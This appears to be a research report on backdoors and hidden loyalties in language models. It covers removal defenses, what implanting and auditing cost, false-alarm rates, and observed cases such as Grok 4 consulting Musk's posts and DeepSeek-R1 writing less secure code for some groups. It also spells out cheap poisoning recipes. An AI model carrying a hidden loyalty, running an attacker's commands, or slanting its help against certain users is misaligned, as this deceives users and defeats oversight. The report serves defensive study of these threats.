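Treating models without testing them first means treating many clean ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, Li and Kim's smaller model scored 23.0 percent before poisoning, 13.6 percent after one of the attacks and 17.6 percent after the full-model treatment. The treated model did better than the poisoned one but scored almost a quarter lower than the original, though the attack caused some of that loss.

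*TARE* proposes separating the two by applying the same defense to a twin model that was never poisoned. In tests on image classifiers, seven of eight standard defenses lowered the clean twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined it. The paper also found that some published claims of defenses that do not reduce accuracy relied on poisoned models whose original training had left them unusually inaccurate, so almost any further training would have improved them.

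*Plato's Form* (2026) describes a service that includes this check. The service learns what backdoors look like from pairs of clean and compromised models, then suppresses only the parts of a customer's model that match. The paper reports that clean models keep their abilities, and that the service did better than six other methods against backdoors adapted to resist it. A model's owner could use the service without the expertise to run the treatment, but would have to hand over the weights.

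### Planting a second backdoor and training it away

A defender can also plant a backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that it learns to ignore the attacker's too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports 115 experiments with this method on an agent with 8 billion weights. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56 percent of the experiments. In some of the others, the attacker's trigger set off the action the defender had planted, so there is good reason to choose a harmless action.

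The second step, training the planted backdoor away, was much more effective. Afterward, the original backdoor worked less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, planting the new backdoor always weakened the original at least somewhat. A defender could therefore plant one trigger of every type they can think of, but the attacker may have used a type they missed.

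When an attacker had installed two to four backdoors together, planting a new one erased only about 36 percent of them, but training the new one away then removed 19 of 21. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also found that removing one backdoor suppressed others, more so when the removal training showed the trigger more often. It proposes that developers plant controlled backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, as a kind of vaccination. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) offers one version for developers, who can plant the dummy during training, and another for recipients, who add it to the finished model and do not need the poisoned data.

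The approach failed when *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested it on a different kind of model, a retriever, which selects the documents a search agent reads. The treatment removed the defender's own backdoor but not the attacker's. This failure is hard to detect, because a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't directly test whether the treatment worked. The obvious substitute is to check whether the defender's own backdoor is gone, but here that check would have wrongly suggested that the attacker's was gone too.

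### Cleaning adapters

A buyer who adds a supplier's adapter to a trusted base model has an advantage because any backdoor must be in the adapter. Deleting the adapter is certain to remove the backdoor, but the buyer also loses the adapter's benefits. A cleaning method is therefore useful only if it preserves some of those benefits.

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the adapter's weights to undo the way a backdoor distorts their direction relative to the base model. This takes less than 20 seconds, and the paper reports that it worked against five attacks on three models while preserving normal performance. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) tests a related method that deletes one direction from each part of the adapter. Fu and Gao found the direction by measuring how the adapter's internal output changed when they added a harmless phrase such as "thank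 you" to a prompt. They did not need the trigger because most changes to a prompt, harmless or not, push the adapter along the same dominant direction. On a model with half a billion weights, the method cut the attack success rate from 60.4 percent to zero in five seconds on a laptop.

The cleaning also weakened behavior the adapter was meant to teach. One adapter had trained the model to begin every answer with a fixed heading, which it did 100 percent of the time before the treatment and 86 percent afterwards. The method also depends on the backdoor being concentrated in one direction. In another model, the backdoor was spread over all directions, and simply shrinking the adapter stopped the trigger only after Fu and Gao had removed 70 percent of the adapter's strength.

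They then retrained the cleaned adapters on five poisoned examples. For most cleaning methods, including LoRA-Patch, one pass through the examples returned attack success to between 91.7 and 100 percent. One pass had no effect on a clean model, so the cleaned adapters still contained something useful to the attacker. But two passes fully compromised the clean model too, so an attacker who can train the model again gains little from what the cleaning left behind. The remnant matters mostly when the attacker can add only a very small amount of new poisoned data. A more thorough version of the cleaning, which removed several directions from both halves of the adapter, eliminated the head start.

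The defender also has to be able to edit the part of the model that contains the backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tried two removal methods on a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers before the rest of the model processes them. Neither method edits that layer, and both mostly failed. On the one model where attack success fell noticeably, the removal attempt may just have damaged the model's output in general.

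### Trapping the backdoor during training

A developer can also try to keep a backdoor from spreading through the model. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) proposes adding a temporary side branch to the model during training. Models tend to learn a backdoor early and by a simpler path than the real task, so the method steers examples that look poisoned into the branch and trains the main network on the rest. Discarding the branch should then remove the backdoor. The method requires no reserved clean data, but only someone who controls the training can use it.

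The paper deals mostly with image classifiers, where a backdoor can be as simple as a colored patch that always makes the model answer "truck". A loyalty may not be as easy to learn, since the one Lamerton and Roger trained took far more examples than a backdoor with one fixed reply. If the model learns the loyalty as slowly as it learns ordinary skills, the branch may not catch it. Li and Kim's targets were also much simpler than a loyalty, since a slanted answer or a refusal doesn't require the model to judge when to act.

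### Options for customers who can only send queries

All the removal methods above require the weights or control over training. The mathematical technique of correcting a model's answers through random questions needs only queries, but it works only for tasks with a simple structure. A customer who uses a model over the internet can still limit the harm a compromised answer does. Fu and Gao built a filter that looks for the structure of commands that download and run software. In a test with six ways of writing the same attack, it blocked all 864 malicious outputs and raised no false alarms. A list of known bad addresses missed two of the six entirely. Using such a filter doesn't require knowing the trigger or having the weights, but it can stop only harm with a recognizable form, so it can't stop biased advice to a voter.

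Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and have them check each other's work. An attacker would then have to compromise more than one company. The protection is weaker if the companies train on the same public text or buy data from the same supplier, because one poisoned source could reach them all.

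## What implanting and auditing cost

Researchers have begun to measure what implants and audits cost, but they report it variously in documents, conversations, tokens, hours and occasionally dollars. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which uses AI agents to look for faults in benchmark questions, gives Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 4.7 as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. With those prices and an assumed $150 an hour for expert staff, we can convert most of the reported costs into rough dollar figures for attackers and auditors.

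### The price of a backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data, which ran to 260 billion tokens for the largest. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents and failed with 100, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would protect large models because they train on more text.

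The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, more than the 287,000 in Banerjee and Aarne's filtering example but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. Having Opus 4.7 write that much text would cost $10.50. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how much poisoned data the attack needed.

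Producing gibberish is about the simplest behavior an attacker could want. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether it would survive later fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor more useful to an attacker, one meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. With 0.1 percent of the pretraining data poisoned, or 100 million tokens, the agent with 4 billion weights produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of prompts when the trigger was text that might occur naturally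 on the target's computer. It did so on 10.5 percent of prompts when the trigger was a rare string.

That amount, 100 million tokens, is about 240 times as much poison as in the gibberish experiment, but at $25 per million tokens it would cost only $2,500 to write. With about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the amount in the 250 documents, the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time. Success also rose with model size, from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. If this trend continues, the same amount of poison will succeed more often as models grow, but nobody has run the experiment at commercial scale.

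Attackers may also have to pay for more poisoned examples than the minimum to be confident that a backdoor will work. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool use in an agent with 4 billion weights, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned fine-tuning examples, and most took hold with about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the usual measure of training progress gave no warning of failure. An attacker who cannot test the finished model would therefore not know whether the backdoor had worked.

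*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent implanted backdoors in models of 0.8 to 3 billion weights at an average cost of $1.74 over 18 runs.

A selective loyalty needs far more data than a fixed trigger. Lamerton and Roger trained one on 60,237 conversations, about 67 times as many examples as they used for their fixed trigger. If each conversation has 2,000 tokens, writing them all would cost about $3,000, which most individuals could still raise.

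### Access, discovery and punishment

These prices leave out getting the poisoned documents into the training data, which may be the attacker's largest expense. Souly's and Hu's teams both assumed the documents were already there. Publishing them costs little, and Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 percent of one widely used training dataset. But the attacker then has to get the documents past the developer's filters and wait for a model to be released, with no chance to correct mistakes in between.

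More poisoned text is also easier to notice. A hundred million tokens would fill about 60,000 documents of the average length in the gibberish study. For the attacker, the $2,500 cost of writing them matters much less than the risk that someone at the developer sees a pattern.

An attacker who needs access to private fine-tuning data or the weights has to recruit an employee, become one, or break in. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker could infiltrate them, but say researchers have studied this less than web poisoning. If recruiting an insider costs $1 million, the $3,000 for the training data that implants a loyalty adds 0.3 percent. Making poisoned data more expensive would therefore hardly affect such an attacker, but requiring a second employee's approval could double the cost, since the attacker might have to recruit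 that employee too.

An attacker's expected penalty is the chance of exposure times the loss if exposed. If an employee would lose the equivalent of $5 million in earnings and freedom, and has a 10 percent chance of exposure, the expected penalty is $500,000. A tamper-proof log that raised the chance to 30 percent would add $1 million, even if it made the implant no easier to find. Penalties mostly deter insiders, since anonymous outsiders and foreign officers have much less to fear.

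Once an insider is in place, making another version of the implant takes roughly the same resources as in the laboratory, though each attempt may also add to the risk of exposure.

### The price of an audit

The auditor wrote 25,000 tokens in each *AuditBench* audit, which would cost 63 cents at the price of Opus 4.7. Reading the answers and running the suspect model would cost extra.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* provides the nearest measured total. Checking one benchmark question with Opus 4.7 cost about $0.60 on average, with averages for individual benchmarks ranging from $0.40 to $0.80. The cost was low partly because the agent mostly reread material it had already processed, which is billed at a tenth of the normal price. Rereading 600,000 tokens costs $0.30 at that rate instead of $3. An auditor questioning a model keeps getting new answers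 and would save less, so $1 is a reasonable guess for a short automated audit.

At $1 each, the 11,648 audits in the main *AuditBench* comparison would cost about $12,000. Lamerton and Roger call testing every combination of principal and activating condition "computationally prohibitive". If that took a million runs at the same price, it would cost $1 million. Most researchers and buyers could not afford this, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could.

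Staff time costs more than tokens. In the table, text costs $25 per million tokens and staff time costs $150 an hour. The two prices marked "measured" come directly from the studies.

| Work | Amount | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues | 420,000 tokens of poison | $10.50 |
| Command-running backdoor, Hu and colleagues | 100 million tokens of poison | $2,500 |
| Narrow loyalty, Lamerton and Roger | 60,237 conversations | about $3,000 |
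| Backdoor by an AI agent, Liu and colleagues | one small model | $1.74 (measured) |
| Check of one benchmark question by an AI agent | one session | $0.60 (measured) |
| Automated audit, Sheshadri and colleagues | 25,000 tokens written | $0.63, plus reading and running the model |
| Bowman's review of the Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs | 2 hours for five models | $300 |
| Blue team in the UK sandbagging game | 240 hours for five models | $36,000 |

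The attackers' figures leave out the computing for training, and the auditors' leave out the computing and the tools that human investigators used.

*AuditBench* left open whether better concealment cost the attacker more than it would cost the auditor to offset it by running about three audits instead of one. At these prices, the two extra audits cost about $2, probably less than the attacker spent on retraining a model with 70 billion weights. But they also produce twenty extra guesses, and if an expert needs five minutes to check each one, that adds $250. The auditor's ability to keep up may therefore depend less on the price of computing than on how quickly someone can tell a true finding from a false one.

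### How the cost grows with model size

Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, so questioning a model ten times larger takes about ten times as much computation. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of data, and larger models usually get more data. With 20 training tokens per weight, as in most of Souly's experiments, a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computation to train.

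Generating T test tokens takes about T/(3D) as much computation as training on D tokens, whatever the number of weights. For the model trained on 260 billion tokens, generating a million test tokens takes about 1/780,000 of the training computation. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the real share is higher but still tiny.

The attacker needed 250 documents at every model size tested, while the cost of an audit grows with model size, though it shrinks as a share of what the developer spends on training. Someone who got the weights for free has no training budget, so for them a larger model just means a more expensive audit.

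Some audits can take longer on a model with fewer weights. The running time of BAIT, a trigger scanner, grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. When Bullwinkel and colleagues compared BAIT with their own later scanner, BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest models, which had 270 million weights but an unusually large vocabulary. It did finish on models with 8 billion weights.

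The cost of scanning training data depends on how much there is. Having Opus 4.7 read all of Lamerton and Roger's conversations would cost about $600 if each is 2,000 tokens long. Having it read 100 trillion tokens of pretraining data would cost $500 million. A developer can therefore afford to have a strong model read every fine-tuning conversation, but has to rely on much cheaper filters for web text.

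### Tools that auditors can reuse

A new auditing tool takes a lot of work to develop but often little to run. Sheshadri and colleagues tested design choices with quick substitutes for full audits, because running a full round of audits for each choice was impractical. The tools that read a model's internal activity needed several stages of filtering before an automated auditor could use their output.

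If a tool costs F to build and c to run on each model, the average cost per model over n models is F/n + c. A tool that costs $500,000 to build and $50 to run averages $50,050 per model over ten models and $100 over ten thousand. Zeng and colleagues built this kind of reusable tool by turning part of what their AI auditors looked for into statistics that a short program can compute for any new model.

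Bullwinkel and colleagues think reuse shifts costs in the attacker's favor, because people share models that are expensive to train and one compromised model can reach many users. That is true when each user has to audit the model separately. If a model library audits the model and publishes the result, one audit protects everyone who downloads it. Zeng and colleagues recommend that libraries show each model's audit status before users download it.

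The attacker can reuse methods too, and the auditor's upfront work is never quite finished, because someone has to find and fix problems in the tests each time training practice changes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a screening test whose false-positive rate was measured only on models trained with one recipe. When the researchers trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the test wrongly flagged two of six. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that trial.

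### Who has enough computing power

A developer auditing its own model has the most resources. One percent of a $500 million training budget would pay for 5 million short audits, far more than the developer would have useful questions for. It also has the training data and earlier versions of the model. Its main weakness is that an insider may have tampered with those as well as the model itself.

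A government institute can buy or borrow a lot of computing power and spread the cost of its tools over several developers' models. Its access depends on what each developer agrees to share. Staff time may limit it more than computing power does, as it did for the blue team in the UK game.

A buyer of open weights has the model but usually not the training data, and may struggle even to run the model. One Jane Street puzzle model has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. A buyer who can't run the model can still compute statistics on one layer at a time, or rely on someone else's published audit.

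More computing power helps when the behavior has some chance of appearing in each test, or when an investigator fails because of an unlucky first guess. It does little against a password, or for an auditor whose method fails every time. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gives an intermediate example, in which sorting the samples better helped more than generating more of them would have. Only one of the 512 samples from its Harry Potter model was related to the backdoor, and the paper's scoring method ranked it second, just behind a meaningless string of digits. Ten times as many samples would probably have yielded about ten related texts among 5,120.

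Access to the training data can help an auditor more than a larger budget. A scan of 100 of Lamerton and Roger's training conversations, which would cost about $1 at Opus 4.7's price, found traces of loyalty to a politician that 450 black-box attempts without the politician's name had missed. A buyer who lacks access to that data can't get it by spending more on questioning the model.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

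Even when a scan is easy to run, acting on its results can take a lot of work. Zeng and colleagues' detector for edited neurons caught 91.4 percent of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of clean ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a model has been edited by about 9.4 (91.4/9.7). The resulting odds depend on how likely an edit was before the scan.

Suppose one model in 10,000 is compromised. Among 10,000 models, the detector will on average catch 0.914 compromised ones and wrongly flag about 970 clean ones, so about one flag in 1,060 is real. If the auditor already had a 5 percent suspicion about a model, perhaps because of a customer's complaint, the calculation is

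0.05 × 0.914 / (0.05 × 0.914 + 0.95 × 0.097) ≈ 0.33,

and about one flag in three is real.

A more precise estimate of the false-positive rate would not make the detector's flags reliable in the first case. If the true rate were 2 percent, near the low end of the range the test allows, one flag in 220 would be real. For half the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 11,000. Confirming a rate that low would require testing about 33,000 clean models without a false alarm. Only the operator of a large library could easily gather that many, and it would have to assume that nearly all were clean.

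False alarms can have ordinary causes. During the development of the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a harmless tutorial on encoding text triggered one. The scanner also labeled clean models "suspicious" because of oddities it found in them, without evidence of a harmful action.

In a library of a million models, 100 of them compromised, Zeng's detector would flag about 91 of the compromised models and 97,000 clean ones. Two hours of an expert's time on each flagged model would cost $29 million, or about $320,000 per implant found. If GPT-6 Astra then audited the flagged models as accurately as it did in Zeng's test, and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, it would reduce the list to about 1,000 models, 66 of them compromised. At $5 per session, the two automated stages and the expert review would cost about $800,000, or $12,000 per implant found.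 The detector's and Astra's mistakes are probably somewhat related, since an odd but harmless neuron could mislead both. All these figures apply only to the kind of edit the detector was built for.

A buyer doesn't have to investigate a flagged model if another would do the job equally well. Rejecting every flagged model rules out about a tenth of the library and lowers the chance of picking a compromised model from one in 10,000 to about one in 105,000. This is worthwhile for the buyer, but less so for the honest suppliers whose models are rejected. A flag from such a scan is a reason to choose another model, but it is very weak grounds for accusing anyone.

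The same detector is much more useful for a few important models. Among twenty models that each have a 5 percent chance of being compromised, it would flag about three, one of them probably compromised. Investigating each flagged model for as long as the UK game lasted would cost about $7,200. If the detector didn't flag a model, the chance that it had this kind of edit would fall from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. Attackers also have more reason to target widely used models, so a library with a limited budget should run the cheap scan on every model and save its experts for the most downloaded of the flagged ones.

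## What has been observed in deployed models

Attackers have the most to gain from tampering with widely used models, but very few such cases have come to light. The clearest is the 2025 poisoning of DeepSeek R1, which is public because the attacker chose to describe it. "Pliny the Liberator" co-wrote the account that Banerjee and Aarne cite. In the other cases that resemble an implanted objective, people first noticed odd behavior in a released model and could show that the behavior was real, but not why the model had it.

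### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. Within days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up what Musk had said before answering a contentious question. When they asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, for example, it searched the social network X for Musk's posts. These users had only black-box access, but Grok displayed its searches and a version of its reasoning, so they could see a step that the answer alone would not have revealed.

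The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behavior and got the model to print its standing instructions. They contained no direction to consult Musk, and for controversial questions they called for sources representing all sides. Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended the behavior, and xAI soon said the same. By xAI's account, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, because xAI had made it, looked for the views of the company or of Musk. xAI changed the instructions to stop this.

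That explanation fits what the users saw, but a model that someone had trained to defer to Musk could have run the same searches. The searches were visible, which counts against a deliberate implant, because an attacker who wanted secrecy would have had good reason to hide them. To investigate further, someone would need the training data and a record of who chose it, and outsiders had neither.

xAI did report deliberate tampering in another case. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of X asked it about unrelated things. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's standing instructions without authorization and had gotten around its review process. Users noticed almost immediately because the behavior appeared in ordinary conversations. Since the change was in the instructions and not the weights, xAI could find it by reading them and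 fix it by restoring the old version.

### Less secure code for some groups

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published a study of code written by DeepSeek-R1. It used the model's public weights to run its own copy, so that filters in DeepSeek's online service could not affect the results, but the test itself was black-box. The researchers gave the model programming tasks, added details about who the program was for, and checked the code for serious security flaws.

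When the prompt did not say who or what the code was for, about 19 percent of the programs had serious flaws. When it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 percent did. When the customer was connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, the model refused to write the program in about 45 percent of attempts, sometimes after planning it in detail in its reasoning.

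An attacker trying to sabotage particular groups could produce this pattern, but it could also arise by accident. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line had given it negative associations with these groups, which affected its programming. The training data might also contain worse code associated with these topics. Examining the weights might reveal the association but not whether anyone intended it. The training data would be more informative, especially if it contained many examples that paired these groups with flawed code, but DeepSeek has not released it.

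An auditor could not detect the rise in serious flaws from a single program, because nearly a fifth of the ordinary programs had them too. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, an auditor would need about 400 programs of each kind. If an attacker kept the rise to one percentage point, the auditor would need about 25,000 of each. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack of this sort, in which a compromised coding model keeps its rate of security holes within the normal range for AI-written software and the developer takes nine months to discover it.

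The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, but not for hidden objectives. It found that agents built on them were much more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given, and that the models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives more often. The first result shows that the models are poorly defended against outsiders. The second shows a slant that is always present, so auditors can find it by asking the models questions. Neither result shows that anyone implanted a hidden objective.

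Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World found in August 2026 that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). Zhou presumably means backdoors that the developers inserted, since Pliny's text gave users a hidden way around R1's guardrails.

### What security companies report

In November 2026, Microsoft published two accounts of how attackers could compromise AI agents through their models. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) presents the Lazarus experiment, which used edited neurons. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen any attacker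 use this neuron-editing technique. Microsoft is well placed to notice attacks because it sells security software and hosts other companies' models.

That statement is weaker evidence than it may seem. It covers only one technique, which Microsoft had only just made public, and doesn't cover poisoned training data. Also, a company can detect an attack only if the attack leaves signs that someone is looking for. If an edited agent ran a harmful command on a customer's computer, security software might catch the command, but an investigator could easily blame a malicious web page or an ordinary error by the agent.

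Attackers already use model files to spread ordinary malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest library of open models. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of the model file. The attacker later altered the chat template, the text that the software wraps around each prompt, so that the model would print the command for unpacking the hidden program.

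That trick did not involve the weights, so it is not an implanted objective in the strict sense. But it shows that some attackers publish compromised models and can get people to download them. It also shows why attackers may not bother with the weights, since a template is a short piece of text that anyone can edit. Because the attacker made the template harmful only later, someone who checked the model when it first appeared would have missed the final step. A user would have to check the whole package again after every update.

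Düzgün could search the entire library because this kind of malware has a recognizable form. Nobody can yet search that way for behavior trained into a model. If all those repositories held models that Zeng and colleagues' neuron detector could analyze, and it wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of them, it would raise more than 300,000 false alarms. Microsoft checks some of the models it hosts for malware, but its *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats poisoning as a separate threat, because a poisoned model contains no malicious code and behaves normally under almost all conditions.

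### Why a thin record settles little

An implant that works stays hidden, so the public hears mainly about failures and about attackers who want publicity. Banerjee calls this survivorship bias and applies it to sabotage in general. Victims are reluctant to admit that their systems were compromised, and other attackers have no reason to advertise. The small number of known cases could therefore mean that implants are rare or that people seldom find them.

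How much we can infer from the public record depends on how likely an implant is to become public. Suppose deployed models contain N implants, and the public learns of each one with independent probability d. The chance that the public learns of none is (1 − d)ᴺ. If d is 50 percent, five implants would all stay secret only about 3 percent of the time, so an absence of known cases would be good evidence that there are few implants. If d is 1 percent, seventy implants would all stay secret about half the time, and even three hundred would all stay secret about 5 percent of the time.

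d could plausibly be as low as 1 percent because someone must examine the model, the method must bring out the behavior, the examiner must recognize it as deliberate, and whoever knows must make it public. If, for illustration, the chances of these were 20, 30, 50 and 50 percent, d would be 1.5 percent. Laboratory studies give some idea of how often methods bring out the behavior, which is often for crude saboteurs and very rarely for narrow loyalties, but nobody has measured the other three chances in the field. With Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, examiners brought out the behavior and published it but could not tell whether it was deliberate.

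There are some reasons to think sophisticated implants really are rare. Insiders risk prison, and Banerjee and Aarne judged that models were not yet capable enough to act on the most dangerous kind of loyalty. Attackers who want money can usually get it with ordinary malware. These arguments depend on attackers' motives and abilities, though, and are weakest for a state that wants long-term influence and can wait for it.

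Better evidence would come from measuring d, the chance that a developer catches an implant. Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which intelligence agencies test developers' security and private companies try to poison frontier models. Suppose the testers planted fifty implants in realistic training runs without telling the people responsible for finding them. If the developer's normal procedures caught forty-five, finding no implants across many real models would be strong evidence that similar implants are rare. If they caught only two, it would be almost no evidence. The testers would have to make sure that nobody deployed the poisoned models, and the result would apply only to implants like those they planted.

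Auditors could also estimate the number of implants with a method biologists use to count animals. Two teams would independently examine the same large set of models and compare their confirmed findings. If one team finds six implants, the other finds five, and three are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5/3 = 10, of which the teams have found eight. Implants that neither team can detect would make this estimate too low. Newer methods might find some of those in stored copies of older models.

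None of this helps if companies find implants and don't disclose them. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to create a center where developers and national security agencies could share information about threats. Its members could then learn whether the public record is thin because audits find nothing or because companies don't publish what they find. The public would learn this only if the center released at least the totals.

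### What developers can say about their own models

Developers' own audits could be the most informative, because usually only the developer has a model's weights, training data and earlier versions. In 2026, much of what developers have published on the subject concerns how well their methods work on planted examples. Anthropic showed that a light version of its pre-release audit could expose three saboteur models that nobody had trained to hide. Microsoft announced that advanced AI agents could spot edited neurons, but its researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted by Pogorelec, cautioned that no scan can prove a model safe.

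Reflecting that doubt, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running agent-written code in isolation, restricting agents' internet connections, and requiring a person to approve commands with serious consequences. Pogorelec adds that a company's own models are exposed too, because an intruder could reach the weights through a compromised account, development system or storage system.

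Even a very good internal audit can't reassure outsiders that a model has no implant the developer's leaders wanted, because those leaders control the audit. A customer who worries about that needs an auditor who doesn't answer to those leaders.

### Audits for government systems

Banerjee and Aarne argue that governments in particular should not rely on black-box audits. In one survey they cite, 64 percent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. A hidden aim in a widely used model could therefore affect intelligence assessments, software and policy advice at once. Because questioning a model is unlikely to uncover a backdoor, they want auditors to examine its weights and training data together, at every saved stage of training as well as at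 the end.

Lamerton and Roger's experiments strongly support Banerjee and Aarne's conclusion about black-box audits. The case for auditing with the weights alone is weaker. Banerjee and Aarne say white-box methods can often detect backdoors that questioning misses, but they cite Anthropic's 2024 probes, which cannot show that a whole model is free of backdoors. The strongest results came from auditors who also had the training data or a clean reference model, so a government that negotiated access only to the weights would miss much of the benefit.

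They also want the government to keep watching a model after it passes. Staff would log what the model does, limit it to narrow tasks and read its reasoning before anyone acts on its output. If the model misbehaved, the government could retire it. Monitoring makes up for part of what an audit misses, since a hidden objective that never shows up in tests may show up in use.

### Who would check for loyalty to the government

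A government audit has a conflict of interest if the principal is someone in the government. Dillingham, Pimpale and Dylan Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, argue that in the United States every institution in a position to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch. CAISI, the National Security Agency and the military have good reason to check whether a model is loyal to a developer or a foreign state, but not whether it is loyal to the officials they work for.

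The executive also has a lot of influence over developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them. The government controls chip export licenses and can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues think an official might not have to ask for a favorable model, because companies could supply one in the hope of better treatment. They point out that the Biden administration pressed social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court found this unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling without deciding whether the pressure was constitutional.

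They propose a technical team that answers to Congress, either in an existing agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on science. The team would have legal authority to test the models that government offices use and would publish its results where possible. Until Congress acts, they want independent researchers to audit the commercial versions, which many officials also use. Developers might welcome this, because a company under pressure to implant a loyalty could reply that auditors would find it.

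Dillingham and colleagues argue from incentives and do not claim that any official has obtained a secretly loyal model. The gap they describe is real but not quite complete. The UK AI Security Institute also studies American models, but it depends on developers' cooperation and is part of another government's executive branch. A congressional team would have political interests too, and might be less eager to investigate when the president's party controlled Congress.

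The temporary solution would do less than its proponents hope. They recognize that most outside auditors can only send queries, and that the team limited to queries failed in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. Independent researchers with the same access could find a constant slant toward a president but would probably miss a loyalty that appears only in rare situations. They would also miss an implant that existed only in the government's version. A developer's claim that auditors would catch any hidden objective would not be credible until the auditors had better access.

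### Open-weight models from China

American officials have a clear incentive to examine models from foreign suppliers, but less access to the people and records behind them. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory.

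The chairs warn that the models' behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The experiments on test models support this as a general warning, but it applies equally to models from any other country. The warning is not evidence that a backdoor exists, and failing to find one cannot refute it. The CrowdStrike study is more specific, but its findings suggest a side effect of political training at least as much as sabotage.

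The chairs' claims about provenance are better supported. Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. A company may then not know that it uses the model, let alone which original to compare it with. One group of the chairs' recommendations, headed "Know What Is Running", addresses this. If someone found an implant in a popular model, an inventory would show which products were affected, though it would not detect the implant itself.

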